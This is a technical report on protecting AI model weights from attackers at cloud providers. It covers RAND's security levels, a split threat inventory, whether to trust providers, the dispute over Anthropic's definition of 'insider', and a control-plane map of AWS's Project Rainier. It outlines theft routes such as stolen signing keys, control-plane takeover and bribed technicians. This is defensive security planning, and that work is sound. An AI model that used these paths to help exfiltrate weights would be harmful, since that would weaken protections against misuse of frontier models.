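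## Entering provider-side attackers in a weight security inventory

The intruders at Microsoft and Hugging Face attacked the companies that held the data rather than their customers. A customer that had listed only the ways into its own systems would have missed this route. Developers use an attack vector inventory to decide which defences they need, so a developer that leaves its provider out of the inventory probably won't plan defences against provider-side attackers.

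RAND's 2024 inventory is the obvious starting point for securing model weights, and later standards build on its security levels. It mentions cloud providers often, but at the lower levels it treats them mainly as a source of protection.

### From a list of attacks to a list of requirements

RAND collected possible vectors from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts. It kept those with evidence of real-world use, those that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched for cases that are not public. This left 38 vectors in nine categories, ranging from password guessing to military takeover.

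The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker:

- OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2: one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3: ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. This class also includes insiders, who have less money but start with access.
- OC4: 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state.
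- OC5: 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and infrastructure that a state has built over decades.

A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.

The scores are rough, since RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their opinions varied widely on supply chain attacks, the category that includes most of the provider cases. RAND does not list cloud providers as a separate group among its interviewees, although some of the industry experts may have worked for one.

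The scores determine the security level of most requirements. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for the five classes, so defences against it start at SL3. RAND and its experts then adjusted the levels to account for other factors, such as the need for several layers of defence. An attack without its own entry has no score, so a requirement to stop it is included in the levels only if someone adds it another way.

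### Where the provider appears in the list

RAND lists Storm-0558 as an example of a supply chain vector called "Services and equipment the organization uses". The other two cloud examples are ChaosDB, a flaw that allowed remote takeover of customers' Azure accounts, and the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, which gave the hacking group Lapsus$ access to 366 companies. The same vector also covers printers, video-call software and the wiring in the walls, and its examples include a theft of customer data from the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system.

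None of the 38 vectors names the cloud operator, the control plane or the hypervisor, but several cover parts of the problem. The stolen Microsoft key fits better under "Access to secret material undermining a protocol", which covers keys that do not belong to the victim, than under "services and equipment". The tokens that the SolarWinds hackers forged for Microsoft's cloud come under vulnerabilities in encryption and authentication. Midnight Blizzard's theft of customers' correspondence would fit "Vendors with access to information". Leaks through memory caches that cloud machines share are mentioned briefly under side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

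This scattering is defensible, since RAND says it grouped the vectors mainly for readability and acknowledges that several overlap. But as a result, no expert had to estimate the probability that someone takes over a provider's control plane.

The scores would be hard to apply to a provider anyway, because they are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security. A hyperscaler spends far more on security, which should lower the scores, but it is also a much more attractive target. It can still have poor security practices in places, as Midnight Blizzard's breach of Microsoft showed.

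RAND also points out that the scores are for one operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A provider attracts attackers who want something from any of its customers. If attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success (a score of 1), 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an intruder who is after another customer's data may never look for model weights. Still, a score of 1 is a weak reason to ignore an attack on a company with so many attackers.

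### The provider's role from SL1 to SL5

The provider's data centres count as the physical protection at SL1, and they also satisfy RAND's SL2 requirement for guarded sites that admit only authorised people. SL2 also requires the developer's security team to review all new suppliers, and a key management system to hold the encryption keys. RAND's example of a key management system is a Google product, so using a provider's own key service seems acceptable at this level. This is sensible for a small company whose likely attackers have $10,000 and a few weeks. RAND advises such companies to rely on established platforms because building their own is more likely to introduce flaws.

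Defences against the provider begin at SL3, though the wording of Appendix B, which describes each measure in full, leaves much open. If the weights are in a cloud, the network must be dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS. Fewer customers share that network, but AWS still runs it. Machines that hold the weights or their keys must not be shared with other organisations. This rule in effect defends against a tenant who breaks out of isolation, although the inventory does not list that attack vector.

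RAND says that any supplier whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material must have security "commensurate with that of the organization", and that someone must validate this. It does not say how a developer should validate the security of a hyperscaler that will not show the developer its hypervisor code.

SL3 also requires that no third-party service have access to the weights. Read literally, this rules out Bedrock and perhaps even ordinary cloud storage, since the provider's service can handle readable weights in both. RAND can't have meant the rule that strictly, since the same level allows weights in a cloud. A developer and its auditor should agree in writing on what counts as access. A workable definition is that the provider has access if any of its staff or systems could obtain readable weights without the developer's help.

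The limits on staff have the same problem. SL3 limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20, but it is unclear whether the provider's administrators count. If 20 of the developer's employees and 30 of the provider's could each order a copy, the true figure is 50. The rule for guards is clearer. They should work for the developer or a high-end security service, not for the owner of the building. In a hyperscaler's data centre, the provider usually employs the guards and controls the building, so the shortcut from SL2 no longer works.

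RAND suspects that the isolation required at SL4 "is not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", though a more specialised service might manage it. The developer's hardware must at least have its own room. Hardware must also limit all continuous traffic leaving the protected setup to a small share of the size of the weights per year, for instance 5%. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, so copying the weights out once would take 20 years. A training cluster that saves a checkpoint every few minutes would exceed this limit if its storage were outside the protected setup, so the storage must be inside. Unless the developer runs the storage itself, the provider's storage service and its administrators must be inside too.

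SL4 adds confidential computing "when available" and requires it to withstand physical attacks, which the GPU versions of the time did not. *security architecture*, a web page about the requirements for SL5, notes that commercial threat models still exclude such attacks. This leaves a gap in protection against the provider's own technicians. Another SL4 rule bars third parties from ever accessing the weights or the protected setup, and a technician who replaces a failed GPU is a third party.

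RAND also requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed completely. An assessor should therefore count two controls that accept the same provider's login tokens as one layer.

At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built hardware that did not exist when RAND wrote its report. Software must come from the developer or an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and similar limits apply to hardware. Because the software rule covers the hypervisor and control plane, a developer could use a hyperscaler's versions only if it was willing to treat the hyperscaler as an extremely reliable source.

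### Later inventories and standards

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to research methods and design know-how and identifies 44 vectors. Its levels supplement the weight levels, so a developer that adopts them inherits the 2024 treatment of providers for its weights. Supply chain assurance begins at the third insight level, and developers also compartmentalize their supply chain at the fourth and fifth. Applied to cloud providers, this could keep any single provider from learning how the whole training system works.

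Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Using different levels needs some care if the same provider handles both, because a network diagram with little research value may still show a thief where the weights are.

The list of attack vectors against model weights has changed little. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints it with the same three supply chain entries: services and equipment, outside code, and vendors with access to information.

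Newer work on SL5 concentrates on controls, not attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centres that develop frontier AI. According to a web edition updated in June, it contains 43 controls and is meant to achieve SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The controls build on SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST. This version gives priority to facilities, hardware and staffing that organisations must plan years ahead. A developer that rents its data centres has to do much of that planning with the provider, probably before the two sign a contract.

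The *SL5 Control Catalog* goes further. It starts from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Department of Defense's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information, then changes some of the controls and adds new ones. This addresses provider-side attackers better than a general duty to review suppliers, because the provider itself has to meet the IL6 requirements. However, a provider with IL6 approval would not necessarily meet SL5, and its approval may not cover the ordinary commercial regions where a developer may keep its weights.

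Providers also influence some of this work. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including data centre operators and chip providers. Their involvement should make the requirements more realistic, but they also have a commercial interest in which requirements they must meet. An assessor should therefore look closely at any control that a provider may certify for itself.

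### Splitting a vector by whose system the attacker targets

A developer can keep RAND's list of attack vectors and add separate entries for the provider. For each vector, the assessor records whose system, employee or secret the attacker is targeting, using one row for the developer and another for the provider. The provider's row should name the layer, such as the hypervisor or the identity system, and have its own scores based on what the developer knows about that provider's defences. The assessor then works out who can put each defence in place and who can check it.

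The table does this for six vectors. The scores are RAND's and are listed in order from OC1 to OC5. The attacks and added requirements are worked examples.

| RAND's vector and scores | Against the developer | Against the provider | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (3, 4, 5, 5, 5) | A caller tricks an employee into approving a login | A caller persuades the provider's support staff to reset an administrator's access | The provider confirms every reset with named people through an agreed channel |
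| Bribes and cooperation (1, 1, 4, 4, 5) | An employee who is allowed to copy the weights sells them | A technician or platform engineer at the provider sells them | Evidence that no one at the provider can reach the machines alone, and memory that its staff cannot read |
| Access to secret material undermining a protocol (1, 1, 2, 2, 3) | A thief takes the key that signs the developer's internal certificates | A thief takes the provider's token signing key | A decryption key that the provider's tokens cannot release |
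| Code vulnerabilities in the access control system (1, 1, 2, 3, 4) | A flaw in the developer's own software lets a user read the weights directly | A flaw in the control plane or hypervisor lets one tenant reach another's data | Machines without other tenants, and prompt notice of flaws that only the provider can repair |
| Additional, less secure copies (2, 2, 3, 5, 5) | A researcher forgets an old checkpoint | A backup, replica or memory dump at the provider contains the weights | Encryption before upload, a list of the copies each service makes, and dates for deleting them |
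| Alternative, less secure access schemes (1, 1, 2, 3, 4) | An emergency account bypasses the second approver | The provider's staff use an emergency route into customers' systems | Approval or at least a log of each use, and keys that the route cannot reach |

Most of the developer's defences don't apply to the provider's rows. Hardware security keys, which RAND requires from SL2 upward, make it much harder to phish an employee, but they don't help if the provider's support desk resets the account. At SL3 the developer screens everyone with access to the weights every six months. It can't screen the provider's staff, so it has to ask for evidence that the provider does and reduce the number of people there who could read anything useful.

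Extra copies are easy to overlook because the developer may think it has already dealt with them. At SL2, RAND requires the developer to control or search for copies across "the organization network", which doesn't include a provider's backup. The vector scores 2 even for amateurs, so at the developer's end it matters from the lowest level. A copy deep inside a hyperscaler is presumably harder for an amateur to reach, so a lower score in the provider's row would be reasonable.

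New scores can move a requirement to a different level. Under RAND's scores, defences against stolen secret material start at SL3. An assessor who believes that only a state could steal a hyperscaler's signing key might give OC3 a score of 1, which would move the requirement to SL4. The same score would be hard to justify for a smaller host after the token forgery at Hugging Face. Developers that use several providers should therefore score each one separately. Storm-0558's success does not prove that RAND's score of 2 for OC4 is too low, because nobody knows how many similar attempts have failed.

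Some vectors don't need splitting. Someone who tries to copy a model by sending it many questions does much the same thing whoever owns the servers. An armed break-in is nearly always the provider's problem first, since the provider controls the building.

### One broad entry or several

Keeping the provider in a single supply chain entry has advantages. RAND wrote its list partly for readers without a security background, and limited the report to measures that AI organisations can take themselves. A small developer can choose and review a provider, but cannot influence how the provider manages its signing keys. Many provider attacks also have the same few remedies, such as encrypting the weights with an outside key and using dedicated machines. Splitting all 38 vectors would produce 76 rows to maintain for one provider and 114 for two.

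A broad entry gets one set of scores, which cannot be right for both a hacked printer and a hacked control plane. The printer gives an intruder a foothold in the office, while the control plane may let the intruder copy the storage that holds the weights. A broad entry also makes it too easy for an auditor to tick off "supplier reviewed" based on a general compliance report. RAND warns that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for gaps in another, and the same is true within a category this wide.

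For a developer at SL1 or SL2, one broad entry for the provider is enough, because the developer's attackers have easier ways in and its own mistakes are a bigger danger than the provider's. From SL3 upwards, the inventory needs separate rows for the provider, but only where they lead to different requirements. It should have at least one row each for the identity system, the control plane, the hypervisor, the management hardware and the provider's staff, with scores for every provider that holds a copy of the weights.

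## Deciding whether the cloud provider is inside the trust boundary

Separate inventory rows for the provider are useful only once the developer has decided which of the people in them it wants to defend against. Trusting someone here means accepting that the weights are lost if that person turns dishonest or an intruder takes over their account. A developer can trust a provider's hardware engineers but not its support desk, or trust the company as a whole without trusting any one person in it.

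### Three positions a developer can take

The simplest option is to trust the provider as a whole. The developer treats the provider's staff and systems as it treats its own, and focuses on logins, permissions and configuration. This suits a small company, because attackers are most likely to get in through its own mistakes. It requires little beyond careful setup and reading some audit reports. However, the developer has no defence of its own if someone breaks into the provider.

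A developer can also trust the provider as a company but defend against its individual employees and intruders. This approach assumes that the provider's management would not steal from a customer and that the provider built its controls as described. Trusting the company more than its employees is reasonable because a provider caught stealing could lose much of its cloud business, while a technician may gain more from one bribe than from years of salary. The developer then needs machines not shared with other tenants, a record of what the provider's staff do, and evidence that no single employee can reach the weights. Dedicated machines cost more, negotiating the rest may take months, and much of the evidence will come from the provider itself.

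The most demanding position is to trust no part of the provider and design the system so that the provider could not read the weights even if its own chief executive ordered it to. The developer has good reason to do this if the provider sells competing models, or if a government could compel the provider to hand over data. The developer has to keep the decryption keys elsewhere and run everything that uses the weights in confidential computing hardware. It gives up hosting services that need readable weights, and the provider's engineers can no longer inspect the inside of a failing machine to find the fault. The developer could avoid the provider by building its own data centre, but it would have to hire and vet the same kinds of staff.

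| Attacker | Trust the whole provider | Trust the company, not each person | Trust none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant who breaks out of isolation | Left to the provider | Partly covered by dedicated machines; storage and networks may still be shared | Covered if the keys and protected hardware hold |
| One dishonest employee, or an intruder with one staff account | Left to the provider | Covered if no one person can reach the weights | Covered, except for physical attacks that the hardware cannot resist |
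| Several employees working together | Left to the provider | Covered only if the controls need more people than take part | Covered, with the same exception |
| Executives who order a theft, or a government that compels the company | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with the same exception |
| The maker of the protected hardware | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The middle position is weaker than it looks, because an intruder who takes over the system that records and approves staff access gains some of the powers of the provider's management, even if the management is honest. A developer that takes this position should therefore ask how many separate systems an intruder would have to control, as well as how many employees would have to collude.

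A developer can decide whether to trust the cloud provider separately for each copy of its weights. It might trust the company that hosts an old model but nobody at the company that hosts its newest one.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 the policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models above certain capability thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with these protections.

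Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the full security standard, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws.

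A footnote divided insiders into two groups. Basic insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, and Anthropic promised robust controls against them. Sophisticated insiders have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access, and Anthropic treated them as out of scope. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

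Anthropic included attacks on cloud infrastructure companies among the supply chain attacks it considered. It also required partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access. But it did not specify whether an Amazon technician would count as an insider, a member of a corporate espionage team or neither.

### Habryka's case and Anthropic's replies

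Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. He posted it on the day Anthropic announced a partnership to host Claude in Microsoft's data centres.

Habryka inferred that copies of Claude's weights sat in many of Amazon's and Google's ordinary data centres, because Claude was available in many of their cloud regions, and that Microsoft's data centres would later hold copies too. He argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order its corporate espionage team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access, and could alter access logs or redirect a new Claude server to a machine of its choosing. Habryka believed that a competent team could extract the weights this way without much difficulty.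 He pointed to Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which describes protections that most data centres did not yet have.

He thought none of the exclusions applied. The thieves would not be working for a state or need unknown software flaws, and everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Corporate espionage teams were in scope, and the policy made no exception for those at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably in violation.

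Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic's practice did not match its written promise, but he did not call its choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, without exception. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether that meant none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

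Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He did not believe that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. He also defended the broader meaning of "insider", citing a CISA definition. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against no matter who employs them, and that their employers have their own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. With models at this level, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and a theft ordered by a hyperscaler's executives would add little to that risk.

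Karnofsky also searched RAND's report on model weights for the word "insider". One passage gives company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests that there are other kinds, but he acknowledged that nearly all the other passages mention only employees. He said that his reading might be the unusual one and that he would press for a clearer policy.

### How many people the word covers

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others who had read the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would have more insiders than the partner companies, and that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

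Karnofsky was counting people with permission to use the weights, while Habryka was counting people who could get access to the machines, because theft doesn't require permission and the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky then confirmed that he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights. He said he had asked colleagues why the footnote was worded as it was and still did not know.

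This concession narrowed the exclusion but reopened the original problem. A data centre manager with no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider in Karnofsky's sense, so Anthropic's promise would still cover a theft by that manager. Karnofsky guessed that people in this position would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not confident. Habryka thought that unlikely. By the end he estimated that hundreds of outsiders, or perhaps only tens, had both motive and opportunity.

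Another participant in the discussion objected that physical access to a server does not amount to access to its data, and cited AWS's Nitro servers, which AWS designed to give its own operators no way to reach the data. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Both claims can be true, because a server with no administrator login can still be vulnerable to someone who opens the case.

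Habryka had the better argument about the wording, because Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", which is an odd place to exclude the staff of other companies. Karnofsky was more persuasive on priorities, because a company trying to keep a model from small terrorist groups has more urgent problems than a conspiracy at Google. But even a company that excludes privileged insiders has to limit what their accounts can do, because criminal groups, which are in scope, often steal an employee's access and use it.

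Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a word other than "insider", or at least a clear definition of "insider". The discussion ended without agreement on whether Anthropic was meeting its commitment. No outsider could have settled the question, because the arrangements with the providers are confidential.

### Anthropic's position since version 3

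Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but says it cannot commit to this alone.

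The policy's table of thresholds and mitigations has no separate entry for cloud providers, but one of the recommendations is relevant to them. If developers were bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, they would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic could then use Google, Amazon and Microsoft as hosts, even though they are rivals, without having to defend against them as companies. Until such a regime exists, the recommendation implies that Anthropic does have to defend against them as companies, at least for models that can automate AI research.

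In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It again defined such insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and did not say whose employees it meant. The report also confirms part of Habryka's premise, that Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, which requires ASL-3 protections, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly.

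The February report lists ten notable security controls. Several protect Anthropic's own devices and staff accounts, for example by allowing only approved software to run on employees' machines. At least two appear to depend on the cloud provider. One uses the cloud's own policy system to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and the other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks. Both are good defences against a stolen Anthropic password, but they would be much weaker against someone who controls the systems that enforce them.

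The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was still in place in August, when Anthropic published its next risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet withstand such insiders or the most capable state attackers. It also expected the problem to get harder as providers of "uneven security maturity" brought new computing capacity online. This describes the exposure more candidly than the 2025 policy did. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so readers of the public report cannot tell whether any of those caveats concern providers.

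People inside the process can find out more. Version 3.4 makes a designated officer responsible for checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. It also requires an external reviewer if a report on models that cross the threshold for automating AI research is heavily redacted, and that reviewer normally sees the redacted parts. An assessor with either kind of access should ask for a direct answer about the provider's employees and executives.

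### Companies that are both developer and provider

Like Anthropic, OpenAI trains and serves models on other companies' clouds. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security controls for models with high-risk capabilities and describes them mostly by type, such as access management and supply chain security. This leaves unclear which of the cloud provider's staff the controls are supposed to stop.

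Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and run clouds. The engineers who operate Google's data centres work for the same parent company as Google DeepMind, so Google DeepMind can reasonably call them insiders. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets security goals using RAND's levels, which makes it easier to compare with outside standards. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) calls for protecting high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Amazon's 2025 framework relies on the security of AWS itself.

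These commitments cover the companies' own models and do not promise customers' models the same protection. If Google protects Gemini against its own data centre staff, it has shown that it takes the threat seriously and may have built controls that customers could use. A customer still needs a contract stating that those controls cover the machines it rents. Google's incentives also differ, because it loses its own asset if someone steals Gemini but may compete with the tenant whose weights it hosts.

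The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Signatories commit to protecting the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, and to stating which attackers their security should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

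In EU law, "provider" means the company that places the model on the market, so in the code it means the developer. A cloud company has duties under this chapter only if it develops such models itself. A developer that signs the code and rents cloud servers remains responsible for its security goal wherever it keeps the weights, and it can be asked whether it counts the cloud company's staff as insiders. The dispute over Anthropic's footnote is a good reason to ask in writing.

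### Evidence on insiders at providers

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on its AI data centres. In 2024, US prosecutors charged him with stealing confidential files on the data centres' chips and software while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. They said that over about a year he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

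Ding stole documents from his employer rather than weights from a tenant, and a terabyte-sized model would be much harder to smuggle out through a notes application. Even so, he was the kind of employee a tenant depends on without meeting, and he worked for a company with one of the strongest security reputations in the industry. The documents could also help someone attack the machines.

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. American staff with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica described this as a security risk and did not identify any theft that had resulted from it. Within days, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer support the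 department's cloud.

This arrangement satisfied a rule about who could access the systems, but left much of the real control with people the rule was meant to keep out. A developer that relies on two-person approval at its provider should ask whether the second person can understand the request and has time to read it. The case also shows that the provider's support staff may work in a different country from the data centre named in the contract, and for a different legal entity.

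Suppliers other than cloud companies have insiders too. According to ai.rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, closed the route the same day and said that nobody had accessed any weights.

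We can't calculate from these cases how often a provider's employee tries to steal from a tenant, but the cases do justify planning for a single dishonest or badly supervised employee. That rules out the first position for a developer with valuable weights. There is no comparable evidence of executives ordering a theft. The reasons to defend against one are that the loss would be permanent and the motive may grow.

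### What the written decision has to answer

A developer should record its position separately for each provider and each class of model, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk should sign it. The record should answer these questions:

- Which copies of the weights does the decision cover, including checkpoints, backups and copies in the provider's own hosting service?
- Which of the provider's employees, contractors and foreign subsidiaries does the developer trust, and with which systems? Job titles are not enough if an administrator can grant herself another role.
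- Does "insider" include any of these people? If so, does the definition depend on permission to use the weights or on the practical ability to reach them?
- How many people at the provider would have to act together to obtain readable weights, and how many accounts or systems would an intruder have to control?
- Does the developer expect to withstand an order from the provider's executives or from a government? If it does not, who accepted that risk?
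- Does the provider, or a company that owns part of it, develop competing models?
- What evidence supports each answer, who produced it, and did anyone test it without the provider's help?
- Do the developer's public commitments, and its security goal under the EU code if it has signed, describe the same attackers as this record?
- What would reopen the decision? A more capable model, a new region, a change of ownership and a breach at the provider should all be on the list.

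## Mapping the control planes and identity systems behind a dedicated cluster

A developer that has decided which people at its cloud provider to trust still has to find out which systems those people operate. Renting a dedicated cluster leaves more systems to check than the name suggests, because the services that start its servers, check logins and store files are usually shared with many other customers.

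### What a reserved cluster still shares

An ordinary training run uses most of these services before training starts. The developer asks the control plane for machines, and the control plane checks the request against the identity system, picks the servers and connects them to the developer's private network. Each machine then downloads its software from a registry, receives temporary credentials and loads the latest checkpoint from storage. If a customer-managed key protects the checkpoint, the storage service also has to call the key management service before decrypting it.

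Other systems run without a request from the developer. A deployment pipeline installs new versions of the provider's software on the servers, monitoring tools collect measurements, and repair tools take failing machines out of use. When the developer opens a support ticket, the provider's engineers may use other tools to inspect the cluster's settings.

Sharing these services costs providers less than running a separate copy for each customer, and it leaves them fewer copies to patch. A service with many users also gets more testing than one built for a single customer. But a flaw in a shared service, or a stolen credential for it, can affect a cluster even when only one customer uses its servers.

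### How to draw the map

The map lists every provider system that could affect the weights. A developer can build it in seven steps:

1. Take each copy of the weights and follow a normal operation from start to finish, such as saving a checkpoint or starting a new server. List every service that the operation needs.
2. Add the services that can act without a request, including updates, repairs, backups, monitoring and support.
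3. Find out what each service depends on. A login service may keep its records in a database that the provider also sells to customers. Stop when a system could no longer affect the weights or when the provider won't say more, and record which it was.
4. Record which of four things each system could do: read the weights, copy them (even in encrypted form), grant someone access to them, or change a limit, such as a network rule or a logging setting.
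5. Record who at the provider can operate the system, in which country and for which company, and whether one person can act alone. Include automated accounts, which may have wider permissions than any employee.
6. Record what the developer can see of the system's use. Note whether logging is on by default, how late the entries arrive, and whether someone who controls the system could also alter the log.
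7. Mark each answer as tested, promised in a contract, published by the provider or unknown.

The powers to grant access and change limits are the easiest to overlook, because a system that has them may never handle the weights. The fifth and sixth steps will probably leave many blanks on the first attempt. The developer should ask the provider to fill them in, starting with the systems that appear in several operations.

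### Project Rainier as a worked example

Project Rainier is a cluster that AWS built with Anthropic, which uses it to train and serve Claude. Amazon says the cluster has nearly half a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 AI chips, spread across several US data centres. Few customers will ever have a more dedicated cluster, yet Amazon describes it as part of EC2, the ordinary AWS service for renting virtual computers.

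Anthropic manages its machines with Kubernetes, open-source software that places programs on servers and replaces them when they fail. AWS sells a managed version called EKS, for which it runs the control plane. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatic transcript of a talk in which Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's head of infrastructure, was discussing the company's work on AWS and said that EKS managed over 99% of its capacity. Amazon's description of Rainier does not mention EKS, but DasSarma's figure makes it very likely that the cluster uses it.

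The table applies the procedure to public descriptions of Anthropic's use of AWS. The entries in the second column are inferred from each system's function. They do not describe known weaknesses.

| Shared system | What it could do to the weights | What AWS has published about its staff | What Anthropic can see, and what is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Grant access; change the rules on where weights may go | Little about who operates it | Anthropic can log requests in its own accounts; AWS's internal records are not public |
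| Kubernetes control plane (EKS) | Start a program with a training job's permissions, and so read or copy | Staff cannot log in or read customer content | Staff actions on the cluster's endpoint, if Anthropic has switched on audit logs; whether it has is not public |
| Internal journal that records changes to the cluster | Alter the cluster's settings | Its purpose, but not its operators | Not public |
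| Storage (S3 and EFS) | Copy; read, unless Anthropic encrypts the files first | S3 and EFS are not among AWS's examples of services without operator access | Anthropic can log access to its own files; where it keeps checkpoints is not public |
| Key management | Unlock files for anyone with permission | AWS names it as a service without operator access | Whether it protects Claude's weights is not public |
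| Server software and its deployment service | Read memory, if someone released altered software | No login; only signed software from an authorised service | The approvers of each release are not public |
| Network control | Open a route out of the cluster | Staff cannot read encrypted traffic | Anthropic can log changes to its own network settings; changes beneath them are not public |
| Software registry and monitoring agents | Run altered code next to the weights | AWS tested its own registry and agents in clusters of this size | Which of them Anthropic uses is not public |
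| Support tools | Possibly change settings or collect diagnostic data | For EKS, a restricted set of actions, all logged | Tools for the other services are not public |

Several entries come from *Under the hood*, by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, which describes how AWS rebuilt EKS for clusters of up to 100,000 machines. Without the third step, a developer would miss systems such as the internal journal, which customers don't rent or configure. The journal keeps the order of every change to these clusters' settings, and AWS had been developing it for more than a decade before adding it to them. The AWS engineering leader who introduced DasSarma said that Anthropic had been using the enlarged version of EKS for six months.

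AWS's guarantees for the Kubernetes control plane are unusually specific. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, the review confirmed that AWS staff have no technical means of logging in to a control plane machine and cannot read the keys that protect the cluster's database or its backups. It also confirmed that any change to the internal tools staff use needs approval from several people.

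Those findings concern AWS employees who use AWS's tools. They don't rule out a software flaw that gives an outsider powers no employee has. The guarantees also cover only the control plane. The customer is still responsible for configuring the machines that run its programs, unless it pays AWS to manage them.

The size of the cluster also affects how far a problem can spread. Jeedigunta and colleagues say that AWS advises most customers to split large applications into separate cells, which limits the spread, but they make an exception for frontier AI because thousands of chips have to work as one system. DasSarma, talking about reliability, said that Anthropic needs a new cluster only when it cannot remove a single point of failure in some other way. A control plane that an intruder could take over is also a single point of failure for security.

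AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads* adds that Anthropic moves work between different uses within this shared environment. That saves money on chips, but one set of permissions and settings may then protect both experiments and finished models. In AWS's own tests, a tool replaced the system image on all 100,000 machines in about four hours. An intruder who could choose the image might spread malicious software just as fast. A developer can keep a single large cluster for training and still store its finished weights in a separate account that training jobs cannot open.

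### Flaws that crossed from one customer to another

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to reach other customers' data from an ordinary customer's account. None of the following flaws depended on sharing a server with the victim, so dedicated machines would not have helped.

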